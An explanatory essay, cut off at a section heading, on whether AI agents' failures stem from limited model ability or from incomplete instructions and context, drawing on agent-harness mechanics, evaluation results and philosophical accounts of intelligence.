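# Are AI agents intelligent, and are they held back by ability or by instructions and context?

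## The dispute, and how language-model agents work

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task in repeated steps. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next action. Programmers adopted these agents first, and companies are now also trying them in customer service, sales and finance.

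Agents often fail, and the people who build and use them disagree about why. Some think the model isn't capable enough for the work. Others blame whoever set the task for describing it badly or leaving out background that anyone would have needed. A company's explanation affects whether it waits for a better model or writes fuller instructions. The dispute also bears on whether agents are intelligent, since many people would count coping with a vague request as part of intelligence.

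### The 2025 essay and its critics

The August 2025 essay *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* argues that the bottleneck is in two jobs that people do, specifying what they want and getting the right information to the model. Its author, whom Haldar calls Casper in a blog post agreeing with the essay, starts by noting that models from OpenAI and Google had just matched gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, yet companies still struggled to get agents through fairly simple office work.

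The argument describes a task in terms of its intent, specification, context and solver. The intent is everything a correct result must satisfy, including requirements nobody has stated. The specification is the written statement meant to convey the intent, and the specification gap is the part of the intent it leaves open. Context is the local knowledge the task depends on, such as documents, notes and the history of earlier decisions. The solver is a language model with tools. Where the specification has a gap, the solver has to guess, using general knowledge from its training and whatever context it has. Casper judges the result by how closely it matches the intent, so a polished answer to the wrong question is a poor result.

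Casper's main example is the request "write a slide deck for a board presentation". A good deck depends on the company's strategy, how long its money will last, which risks worry the board, what people said at the last meeting and which subjects are taboo. Some of this information is in documents and inboxes, and some is only in people's heads. A mathematics problem, by contrast, can be stated in full in one paragraph. Casper therefore divides work into "easy targets" and "hard targets". Easy targets, such as mathematics and coding, have settled specifications, need little local context and can be checked quickly. Hard targets, such as product strategy, operations, sales, compliance and most corporate routines, have shifting specifications, hidden constraints, noisy context and no quick check. He counts much of science as easy, but one reader doubted that because laboratory work relies on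 know-how that practitioners pass on without writing it down.

The contrast between olympiad problems and slide decks is a weaker argument than it looks, because the two differ in how easily anyone can check an answer as well as in specification and context. Checkable answers make good training material. Casper notes in a footnote that mathematics offers plenty of well-posed problems with verifiable solutions, and that developers can easily generate more. So models may do better at mathematics partly because developers could train them harder on it, which would be a difference in ability. Telling the explanations apart would require changing the information a model is given while keeping the kind of work the same.

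Casper relies more on a thought experiment about a model ten times smarter but with the same limited context. Casper suggests its board presentation would probably be a bit better but still not great, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when the brief stays poor. This must be true for a fixed input, as a made-up case shows. Suppose two companies have identical files, but one board wants a plea for new investment and the other wants a plan for cutting costs, and neither would accept the other's deck. A model that sees only the files gets the same input both times. If the two requests are equally likely, it can satisfy the board at most half the time, however intelligent it is.

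The argument is weakest where it assumes that the input is fixed. A single question to the chair would raise the success rate from 50% to 100%, and a smarter solver seems more likely to know to ask it. Readers who discussed the essay online raised this objection. One wrote that junior engineers also get vague assignments, but are intelligent enough to notice what they don't understand and ask about the purpose and background of the job. If agents can't do that, the bottleneck is intelligence. When a defender of the essay replied that a brilliant executive would also flounder in an unfamiliar boardroom, others answered that a good executive with a few weeks to prepare would collect the context.

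Another objection was that if every failure is blamed on whoever set the task, the claim that models are intelligent enough becomes impossible to test. Commenters on the essay pointed to failures that are hard to explain this way. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had reportedly had trouble telling which of 5.11 and 5.9 is larger, a question that contains all the information needed to answer it. Commenters also said that models often do worse than a person would, even after several rounds of feedback and added information. This objection is useful because if models lacked only information, supplying it should close the gap.

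The defenders' best counter-reply was that human teams have the same trouble. Explaining a problem to someone else is slow and loses information, and software managers have known for decades that it can be quicker to let the person who understands the problem do the whole job. Nobody concludes that the colleague is stupid. Intelligence doesn't include knowing what another person wants without being told, and many junior engineers also start work without asking questions. This reply answers the demand that agents know what people want without being told, but it barely addresses the objection that they should ask.

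In support of the essay, Haldar adds that extremely few companies can state the steps, decision points and logic of their own routines, and that a smarter model won't do this for them. He proposes that the client write a benchmark, a set of example inputs with the ideal output for each, and that the agent's builder reach an agreed score on it.

Casper's own first remedies are similar. He suggests recording meetings and decisions, opening up data that sits in local files, and building memory systems that agents can browse. In the longer term, however, he wants models that keep learning on the job and absorb a company's context into their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that they infer what people want as a long-serving employee does. He calls these open research problems. Solving them would improve the models themselves, which fits poorly with the essay's title.

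### One agent, one presentation

Much of the argument depends on the information an agent has when it acts. A model by itself takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness is the software that turns the model into an agent. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model requests, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop, but the makers of Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, use "harness" for everything that isn't the model.

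*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that runs on the user's computer. An agent could use the same cycle to prepare a board presentation. For example, an employee of a small company might type "Prepare the slides for Thursday's board meeting" (the company and its figures are invented).

1. The harness builds the prompt, the full text that goes to the model. It includes standing instructions, a description of each tool, the rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the employee's one sentence.
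2. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a list of the files in the folder.
3. The harness runs that command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back, because the model remembers nothing of the previous call.
4. The model asks for last quarter's slides and then for a spreadsheet, which shows €4.2 million in the bank and costs of €350,000 a month. It works out that the money will last twelve months, and requests a tool that writes the slides.
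5. When the model produces a message and no further tool request, the turn ends and control goes back to the employee.

The prompt grows with every pass, but each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can read and write in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that models recall the window's contents less accurately as the text gets longer, even before the window is full. An agent can therefore miss a fact in the company's files because the fact never reached the window or because the model didn't use it once it was there.

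Now suppose the board rejects the deck because the slide on cash is wrong. The cause can't be determined from the slide alone. If the model had both figures and divided them incorrectly, the model is at fault. If the harness's spreadsheet tool returned only the first of two sheets, and the current costs were on the second, the model couldn't have calculated the right figure. Perhaps costs rose to €420,000 in the spring and only the finance director knows. Then the money will last ten months, and the agent did correct arithmetic on outdated data. Or the board may have wanted the figure to include planned hiring but nobody told the agent, which is a specification gap.

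The word "context" is also ambiguous, as the finance director's knowledge shows. Anthropic uses it for the text in the model's input, while Casper uses it for the knowledge the task needs. "Missing context" is needed knowledge that isn't in the input.

Engineers were already changing their vocabulary along these lines when the essay came out. "Prompt engineering" had meant finding good wording for a request. According to *From Prompt Engineering to Context Engineering*, AI4RA's guide for university research administrators, the term "context engineering" spread in mid-2025 after Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and a former OpenAI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, endorsed it. Karpathy described it as filling the context window with "just the right information for the next step". In September Anthropic called it the natural progression of prompt engineering. An agent takes many steps, and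 someone or something has to choose, store and arrange the model's input for each one.

An agent can also end its turn by asking a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is evidence against the claim, made by some of the essay's critics in the online debate of 2025, that models have no ability to recognise when they should stop and ask. Of the stops the agent initiated, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic warns that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect the count. Users also interrupted the agent, most often (32% of interruptions) to supply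 missing technical context or corrections. Because that category combines the two, it doesn't separate problems of context from problems of ability.

Whether an agent asks the user for missing details depends heavily on the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests that gave agents deliberately incomplete instructions for administering software systems. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, asked the user in 38.3% of runs in a harness called OpenCode and in 44.5% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and acted without asking in 83.0%. The harness also made a difference. Codex-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's harness includes a ready-made tool for asking.

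These numbers partly support the critics. Models facing the same gaps in their instructions behave very differently, so the instructions can't be the only cause. But readiness to ask may be more a habit than a sign of intelligence. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and a model that asks a lot isn't necessarily asking about the right things.

### Attributing a failure by changing one thing at a time

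Testers can investigate whether the brief or the model caused a failure by rerunning the task with one thing changed. This addresses the worry that blaming the brief makes claims about the model's ability unfalsifiable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the test itself first, since a broken dependency, an out-of-date file or a malformed task can make a correct action look like a mistake. The tester then changes the agent, the harness or the environment, one at a time, and checks whether the failure goes away.

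Faulty tests are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, while the grading program looks in one particular place. An agent can write a working script and still fail because it saved the file elsewhere. The same guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive harness. The model had not changed, so the 53-point difference came from the test and the harness. The published comparison changes the grader,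 the wording and the harness together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

If the test is sound, three measurements are enough for a first estimate of how many of a model's failures come from lack of ability and how many from its instructions and context. In an invented example, 100 office tasks each have a full brief and a short one. The model succeeds on 80 with the full brief and 30 with the short one. A skilled person given only the short brief succeeds on 60.

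| Tasks | Model, full brief | Person, short brief | Model, short brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 30 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 20 | succeeds | fails | fails |
| 20 | fails | fails | fails |

The model fails 70 tasks with the short brief. It would fail 20 of them even with full information, so better instructions won't help there. On another 20, the skilled person also fails with the short brief and the model succeeds only with the full one, so it is fair to attribute those failures to the brief. The skilled person completes the remaining 30 with the same short brief.

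The dispute over the essay is mostly about those 30 tasks. Casper's side can point out that a fuller brief rescues them, the other side can point out that a better solver does, and both are right. Improving the brief rescues 50 tasks and putting a person in the model's place rescues 30, which adds up to more than the 70 failures because the same 30 tasks appear in both totals. Ability explains 20 of the 70 failures (29%) if those 30 are counted against the brief, and 50 (71%) if they are counted against the model. Which way to count depends on whether filling in an incomplete brief is part of the job. Further measurement can't settle that, but an experiment can establish how many tasks are in dispute.

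The table assumes that the successes are nested: the person completes every task that the model completes with the short brief, and the model with the full brief completes every task that the person does. Real results may not be nested. With the same three totals, 10 of the person's 60 successes could fall among the 20 tasks that the model fails even with the full brief. The person would then complete only 50 of the 80 tasks that the model can complete with the full brief. If the model's 30 short-brief successes were all among those 50, the contested group would shrink from 30 to 20, and the group that only the model with the full brief completes would grow from 20 to 30. An experimenter therefore needs the result for each task, since subtracting averages can mislead.

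Each task also needs several attempts, because agents succeed and fail partly by chance. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every task four times. One pairing of model and harness solved 82% of 45 software repairs at least once, but 63% on an average attempt.

They mainly studied the harness, which the invented example holds fixed. They tested four models with four harnesses on the same tasks, so that they could change either one while keeping the other fixed. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 planning tasks with very long inputs, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 12.67 out of 100 in the harness Pi CLI and 87.00 in Codex CLI. Someone who saw only the lower score would have called the model incapable. The same switch raised DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview from 29.00 to 50.67, a gain of 22 points compared with MiniMax's 74.

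The effect of a harness depends on the model inside it and on the kind of work. On the software repairs, moving from OpenCode to Codex CLI cut MiniMax's average from 62.78 to 30.56 but raised DeepSeek's from 32.22 to 36.11, putting DeepSeek ahead. Any conclusion that a result is due to the model or the harness therefore holds only for the pairing and tasks tested. Some of the 20 tasks a model fails with a full brief may also be failures of the harness rather than the model.

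Other evidence suggests that many failures persist when the harness changes. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 6,028 records of agents at work, with leading models running both in their makers' own harnesses and in a plainer one called Terminus-2. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the dominant failures in both settings, which the researchers interpreted as a persistent "capability gap". That interpretation is plausible for the wrong facts and faulty algorithms, but failures on hidden tests are harder to interpret because a test can check for something the task never mentioned, as with the script and its unstated location. The comparison changed the harness but not the task descriptions, so it can't show how many of those failures a fuller description would have prevented.

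## The argument that language models already have general intelligence

Some agents fail at a task when given a short brief but succeed when given a full one. Whether that counts against their intelligence depends on what intelligence is. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that large language models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. They are writing about models in general, not agents in offices. But if they are right, trouble with vague requests is no more evidence that an agent lacks general intelligence than it would be for a new employee.

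### The argument step by step

Their argument runs as follows.

1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of ability. Breadth is ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within them. There is no exact threshold, but clear cases show roughly what is enough: people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
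2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or better-than-human performance. No individual person is perfect or has mastered everything.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same evidence should count for machines.
4. Leading models supply as much of this evidence as people do, or more.
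5. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what the models do, unless some objection defeats it. Chen and colleagues consider ten objections and reject them all.

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence in the fourth step. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two.

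Critics first attacked the definition, which starts from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, points out that this is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". The list of domains mostly solves this problem, since anyone can check whether a system does mathematics or writes stories without first defining cognition.

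Daniel Story raises an objection that is harder to answer in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He complains that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the human range of abilities, but call it human-centred bias when critics mention abilities that need a body. If the human range is the standard, leaving out part of it needs a reason. The standard also matters for vague requests, because working out what a colleague wants is plainly a cognitive task that people can do.

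Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single ability. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title is yes in one sense and no in another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik shares this doubt, according to a summary of her views in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026). She notes that some of the abilities people call intelligence can interfere with each other, as when the drive to reach a set result crowds out exploration.

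This evidence doesn't establish that language models can handle vague requests that depend on a company's context. Olympiad medals and PhD-level problems are the easiest items in the expert tier to measure, but both involve problems that somebody has already stated in full. Ordinary conversation is better evidence about vague requests, since even small talk requires guessing what the other person means. But small talk with a stranger doesn't depend on a company's files or on what its board said last month. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a system can fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that excellence at one type of task doesn't establish ability outside it.

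### Goals, learning and pattern-matching

The ten objections are that language models only parrot their training data, have no model of the world, understand only words, have no body, lack agency, lack a sense of self, learn inefficiently, make things up, bring too little economic benefit, and have an alien kind of intelligence. Three of these are directly relevant to agents that need careful briefing.

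Language models don't start anything unprompted, and even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues accept that models lack this kind of agency but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks, and argue that such a system would be intelligent.

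Will Conner wrote on Daily Nous that a student essay would need much more argument than that. He finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations and adapting how one pursues them. In support of this idea, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so if the system can't determine what is worth doing, the general intelligence belongs to its user.

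The oracle comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands that a system choose its own ultimate purposes, since a surveyor who takes every job from a manager isn't less intelligent than one who works freelance. But it is a poor answer when the question is whether a system can form subgoals, which serve a larger goal. The agent preparing the board presentation formed the goal of finding last quarter's slides, though nobody had mentioned them, and another commenter on Leiter Reports pointed out that reasoning models visibly set subgoals and return to them after a dead end. An oracle that answers each question exactly as put would never pursue the subgoal of finding out what the board wants, so the comparison leaves out the ability that matters most when instructions are vague.

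Some critics object that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi, writing on Daily Nous, thinks this reply overlooks how large the difference is. In her view, a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model relies on sheer quantity. Joscha Bach, an early researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI), similarly told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better.

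The chess comparison is sound for a skill someone has finished learning, but office work keeps requiring new learning. Training on public text won't teach a model how a particular company prefers to present its losses, and a colleague who learns that from three old slide decks is more useful than one who needs three hundred. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If general intelligence includes coping with the unfamiliar, as it does for him, then learning speed is part of it.

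The original objection still fails, because the amount of text used in training is the wrong thing to measure. A trained model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, and it may need only a few examples even though its training took billions. The relevant quantity is how much someone has to tell or show a trained model in a new workplace, and testers can measure that directly.

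The third objection is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. Johnson points out that, if so, they must fail on truly new problems. This is the most testable of the objections, and in its strict form it is false. Olympiad problems are new each year, and models have reached gold-medal level on them. OpenAI has since disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model produced the proof and another of its models then formalised and verified it.

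Some critics make the weaker claim that models can interpolate between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. One commenter on Leiter Reports answered that this distinction is hard to apply when inputs have very many features. As a simplified example, suppose a new text has a 90% chance of falling within the range of the training examples on any one feature, and that the features are independent. The chance that it falls within the range on all of 100 features is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. By this measure, almost everything a model does with a new text is extrapolation, so the critics need another way to describe what models can't do.

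Research on the internal workings of models also counts against the view that they only parrot text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review evidence that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts and that models contain circuits, groups of connected components, that carry out symbolic reasoning in several steps. A critic can still say that this is only more elaborate pattern-matching, but the critic is then making a claim about which internal processes count as intelligence and no longer predicting which problems a model will fail.

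### Whether people and models are comparable black boxes

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a short reply later published in *Nature*, disputes the third step, the rule that the same behaviour should count equally for people and machines. Vannacci argues that the rule treats both as black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs, although only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and the concept of intelligence comes from them. Engineers built language models, and they are known to work by statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or part of a word). Vannacci says this principle is enough to explain what models do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

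By Vannacci's test, people would stop qualifying as intelligent if neuroscientists one day fully explained how a brain produces a chess move or a joke, because a known mechanism would then account for the brain's behaviour. But intelligence can consist of a mechanism, so describing the mechanism doesn't show that intelligence is absent.

Vannacci also conflates two kinds of explanation. "It was trained to predict the next token" explains how a model got its weights, much as natural selection explains how people got their brains, but not why those weights produce a correct proof one time and a muddled one the next. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". The models may not be black boxes in the way brains are, but the known principle is far from a full explanation of any particular answer.

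The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing on both blogs, makes a better argument from the same starting point. He agrees that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but argues that the inference should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is normally enough to tell you that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree. It would not be enough if you knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit and that you might be looking at some of it. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers have optimised language models to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so using those signs as the test is circular.

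Training on human conversation can make fluent talk much weaker evidence of intelligence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system is as likely as not to be intelligent, and an intelligent one would talk fluently 90% of the time. If an unintelligent system would do so only 1% of the time, hearing fluent talk raises the probability of intelligence from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99%. If training on a lot of human conversation would let even an unintelligent system talk fluently 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%.

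Maudlin's point badly weakens the evidence from conversation. It weakens the evidence from new problems less, because copying the look of a proof doesn't make the proof correct. The third step of the argument should be amended to say that behaviour is evidence of intelligence in machines, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else could have produced the behaviour. With that change, Chen and colleagues still have a fairly strong case that models have broad problem-solving ability. Their case that models understand people is weaker, because much of the evidence is the kind of talk that models learned to imitate.

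Feser rejects the whole approach. He argues on conceptual grounds that computers can only simulate intelligence, because they process the physical form of symbols and not their meaning, just as a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but not that computation isn't thought, so the analogy assumes what Feser needs to show. One of his readers asked how people learn meanings, given that a child also has access only to sounds, sights and other people's behaviour. Anyone answering this would have to explain what the child gets from these that a model can't.

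The claims have become bolder since February. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society, a researchers' association, noted that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test is generally accepted. But philosophers and computer scientists have developed several detailed standards of intelligence, and three of them lead to different conclusions about an agent that does well only when someone has briefed it well.

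### Success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They write it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, described by the actions it takes after any given history of observations and rewards.
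- μ (mu) is one environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
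- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can calculate this score for a real agent, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The score is useful because it makes a concept precise, and that concept settles one of the disputes about agency. Needing someone else to set the goal isn't a defect, because the reward comes from the environment and an agent doesn't choose what counts as success. The psychologist Steven Pinker also holds that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself and has to come from outside the system.

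Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of AGI in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an expanded version of their reply in *Nature* to the comment. They object that current models lack persistent goals and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes. But Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require an agent to have goals of its own. Dependence on people for evaluation and correction is a more serious objection, because it lowers the agent's reward wherever nobody is there to help.

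Although the goal comes from outside the agent, it needn't be stated in words, and the agent may have to discover what brings a reward. The two companies with identical files but boards that want different decks can be treated as two equally complex environments, with a reward of 1 for the right deck and 0 for the wrong one. With nobody to ask and only one attempt, every agent averages 0.5 across the two. The missing information lowers every agent's score equally, so it can't make one agent less intelligent than another. If each board has a chair who answers questions, and each question reduces the reward by 0.1, an agent that asks once gets 0.9 in both environments, while one that guesses still averages 0.5.

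By this standard, an agent that does well only with a good brief has some intelligence, because environments that include a good brief count too. It has less than an agent that also does well when it has to find the available information itself. Lacking information that an agent had no way of getting does not count against it.

### The right inner process

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw little point in disputing whether a machine thinks if it can pass for the person well enough. Johnson notes that researchers at the University of California San Diego ran such a test in March 2025, and judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

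In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. The machine stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, all written in advance by programmers. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as the programmers could make them, but Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on the process that produces the behaviour.

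Nobody could build this table. If the judge could sensibly type any of 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the table would need 10^60 branches, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Maudlin, who uses the example against Chen and colleagues, says the table's size doesn't matter because the argument is conceptual. The example does refute a definition of intelligence based on answers alone, but it doesn't show that language models resemble the table. A model has far too few weights to store replies to everything people type, so it has to compute most of them, partly through the circuits that Keller and Eisenmann describe. Maudlin adds that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

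The programmers of Block's machine could include every vague request in its table, each followed by the perfect clarifying question. The machine would then handle short briefs better than any employee without being intelligent, while a thoughtful person who knows nothing about the company might fail with the same briefs. So if intelligence depends on a system's inner process, needing a good brief is at most a clue to how the system works and doesn't settle whether it is intelligent.

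Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same final ratings. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or held back from a firm judgement. The models tended to give confident ratings even when they were told explicitly that the evidence was uncertain. An agent needs to notice that it doesn't know enough before it can ask a useful question, so this difference could explain some failures with short briefs. But the experiment dates from 2025 and tested models older than today's, and developers can train models to express confidence differently, so it is weak evidence for a permanent difference in kind between people and models.

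How much such a clue matters also depends on which inner process intelligence requires. Feser says it requires a grasp of abstract concepts and of how to combine and reason from them. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, current models can reproduce what is needed. Until people agree on the process, they can use this standard to rule out the lookup table, but not to settle whether an agent that needs a good brief is intelligent.

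### Relevance and what a speaker means

The remaining standard is the ability to judge what matters in a vague request and what the speaker wants. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the problem of judging what matters in 1969, when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. To prove that a person could telephone someone, they had to state that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Logic doesn't supply such facts by itself, and the difficulty of having to state them all is called the frame problem. With 100 possible actions and 500 facts that might change, a programmer could need up to 50,000 statements, each specifying that one action doesn't change one fact.

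Daniel Dennett broadened the frame problem into a problem about relevance in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). He imagines a robot that learns its spare battery is in a room with a bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't realise that the bomb will come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how the wagon's wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, stands outside the room listing thousands of them so that it can ignore them.

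Language models avoid the 1969 version because nobody writes axioms for them, but they still face Dennett's version. An agent with 400 company files has to judge which ones are relevant to the board's decision, open those, and at some point stop looking and either write the slides or ask. Someone who writes a careful brief has already done much of that work for the agent. Antipov reports an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in which a chatbot explains how to fix a dishwasher. It says to press the red button to the left of the door, but there are two red buttons. A person would look at the machine, compare it with the instruction and probably work out which button was meant. Mitchell doubts that being able to write the instruction means a model could apply it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

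Paul Grice's work covers the second half, what a speaker means. In *Meaning* (1957) he proposed that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to affect the hearer, partly through the hearer's recognising that intention. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975) he explained how people convey more than their words say. Hearers assume that a speaker is cooperating by giving enough information but not too much, saying what they believe to be true, keeping to the point and being clear. Suppose someone standing beside a stopped car says he has run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver can reasonably infer both, because the reply would be pointless if the passer-by thought otherwise.

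"Prepare the slides for Thursday's board meeting" works the same way. The employee didn't ask for current figures or for slides the board could get through in one meeting, but the request makes little sense unless both are assumed. An agent that uses last year's figures because nobody specified the year has misunderstood a good instruction. By this standard, that is a failure of intelligence, even though a longer brief would have prevented it.

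Grice's account also implies that speakers can convey only what they give the hearer some means of recognising, through the words, the situation or knowledge they share. If only the finance director knows that costs rose in the spring, the employee who typed the request didn't mean the higher figure, and an agent couldn't find it by interpreting the request, however skilfully. The intent behind a task, meaning everything a correct result must satisfy, therefore includes more than what the speaker means. An agent can understand a request completely and still produce the wrong slides. It might avoid this only if it also had a habit of checking whether figures are up to date or asking who would know, which falls under Dennett's problem.

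### Whether working out intent is part of intelligence

Brian Leiter, a law professor who runs the blog, cited findings by law professors that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges often have reasons they don't write down, such as views on social policy, while models learn from the written opinions. A commenter replied that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Leiter answered that it makes models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing.

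Both descriptions fit the same facts, but which fits better depends on whether a reader could have worked out the reasons from the text. If a judge's rulings keep departing from the stated doctrine in the same direction, an attentive reader of the opinions might notice, and a model that doesn't has missed something in its own material. "Ignorance" is the better word when the reasons leave no trace in the text.

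The definition of intelligence can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose two agents each try 100 office tasks twice, once with a full brief and once with a short one that omits information the agent could find. The first agent succeeds on 80 tasks with the full brief and 30 with the short one, while the second succeeds on 70 and 65. If intelligence is what a system can do once it knows what someone wants, the first agent is more intelligent, by 80 to 70. If it also includes finding that out, the short-brief results count too. If those results make up a share w of the total score, the first agent scores 80 − 50w and the second 70 − 5w, so the second is ahead when w is above 10/45, or about 22%.

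No experiment can determine the right value of w, but Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence rules out zero. It covers almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, and their list of domains includes practical reasoning. People spend much of their working lives finding out what clients, managers and colleagues want, so under that definition an agent that always fails at this lacks part of general intelligence, even if it solves many olympiad problems.

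## Puzzles, mathematics and research problems stated in full

When a task is stated in full, a failure must come from the model, the harness, the time and computing power available, or the test itself. Such tasks come closest to measuring ability alone. They can show whether ability still limits agents and how fast that limit is changing, but not how often ability is the problem in office work, where instructions are seldom complete.

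### The olympiad problem that models missed

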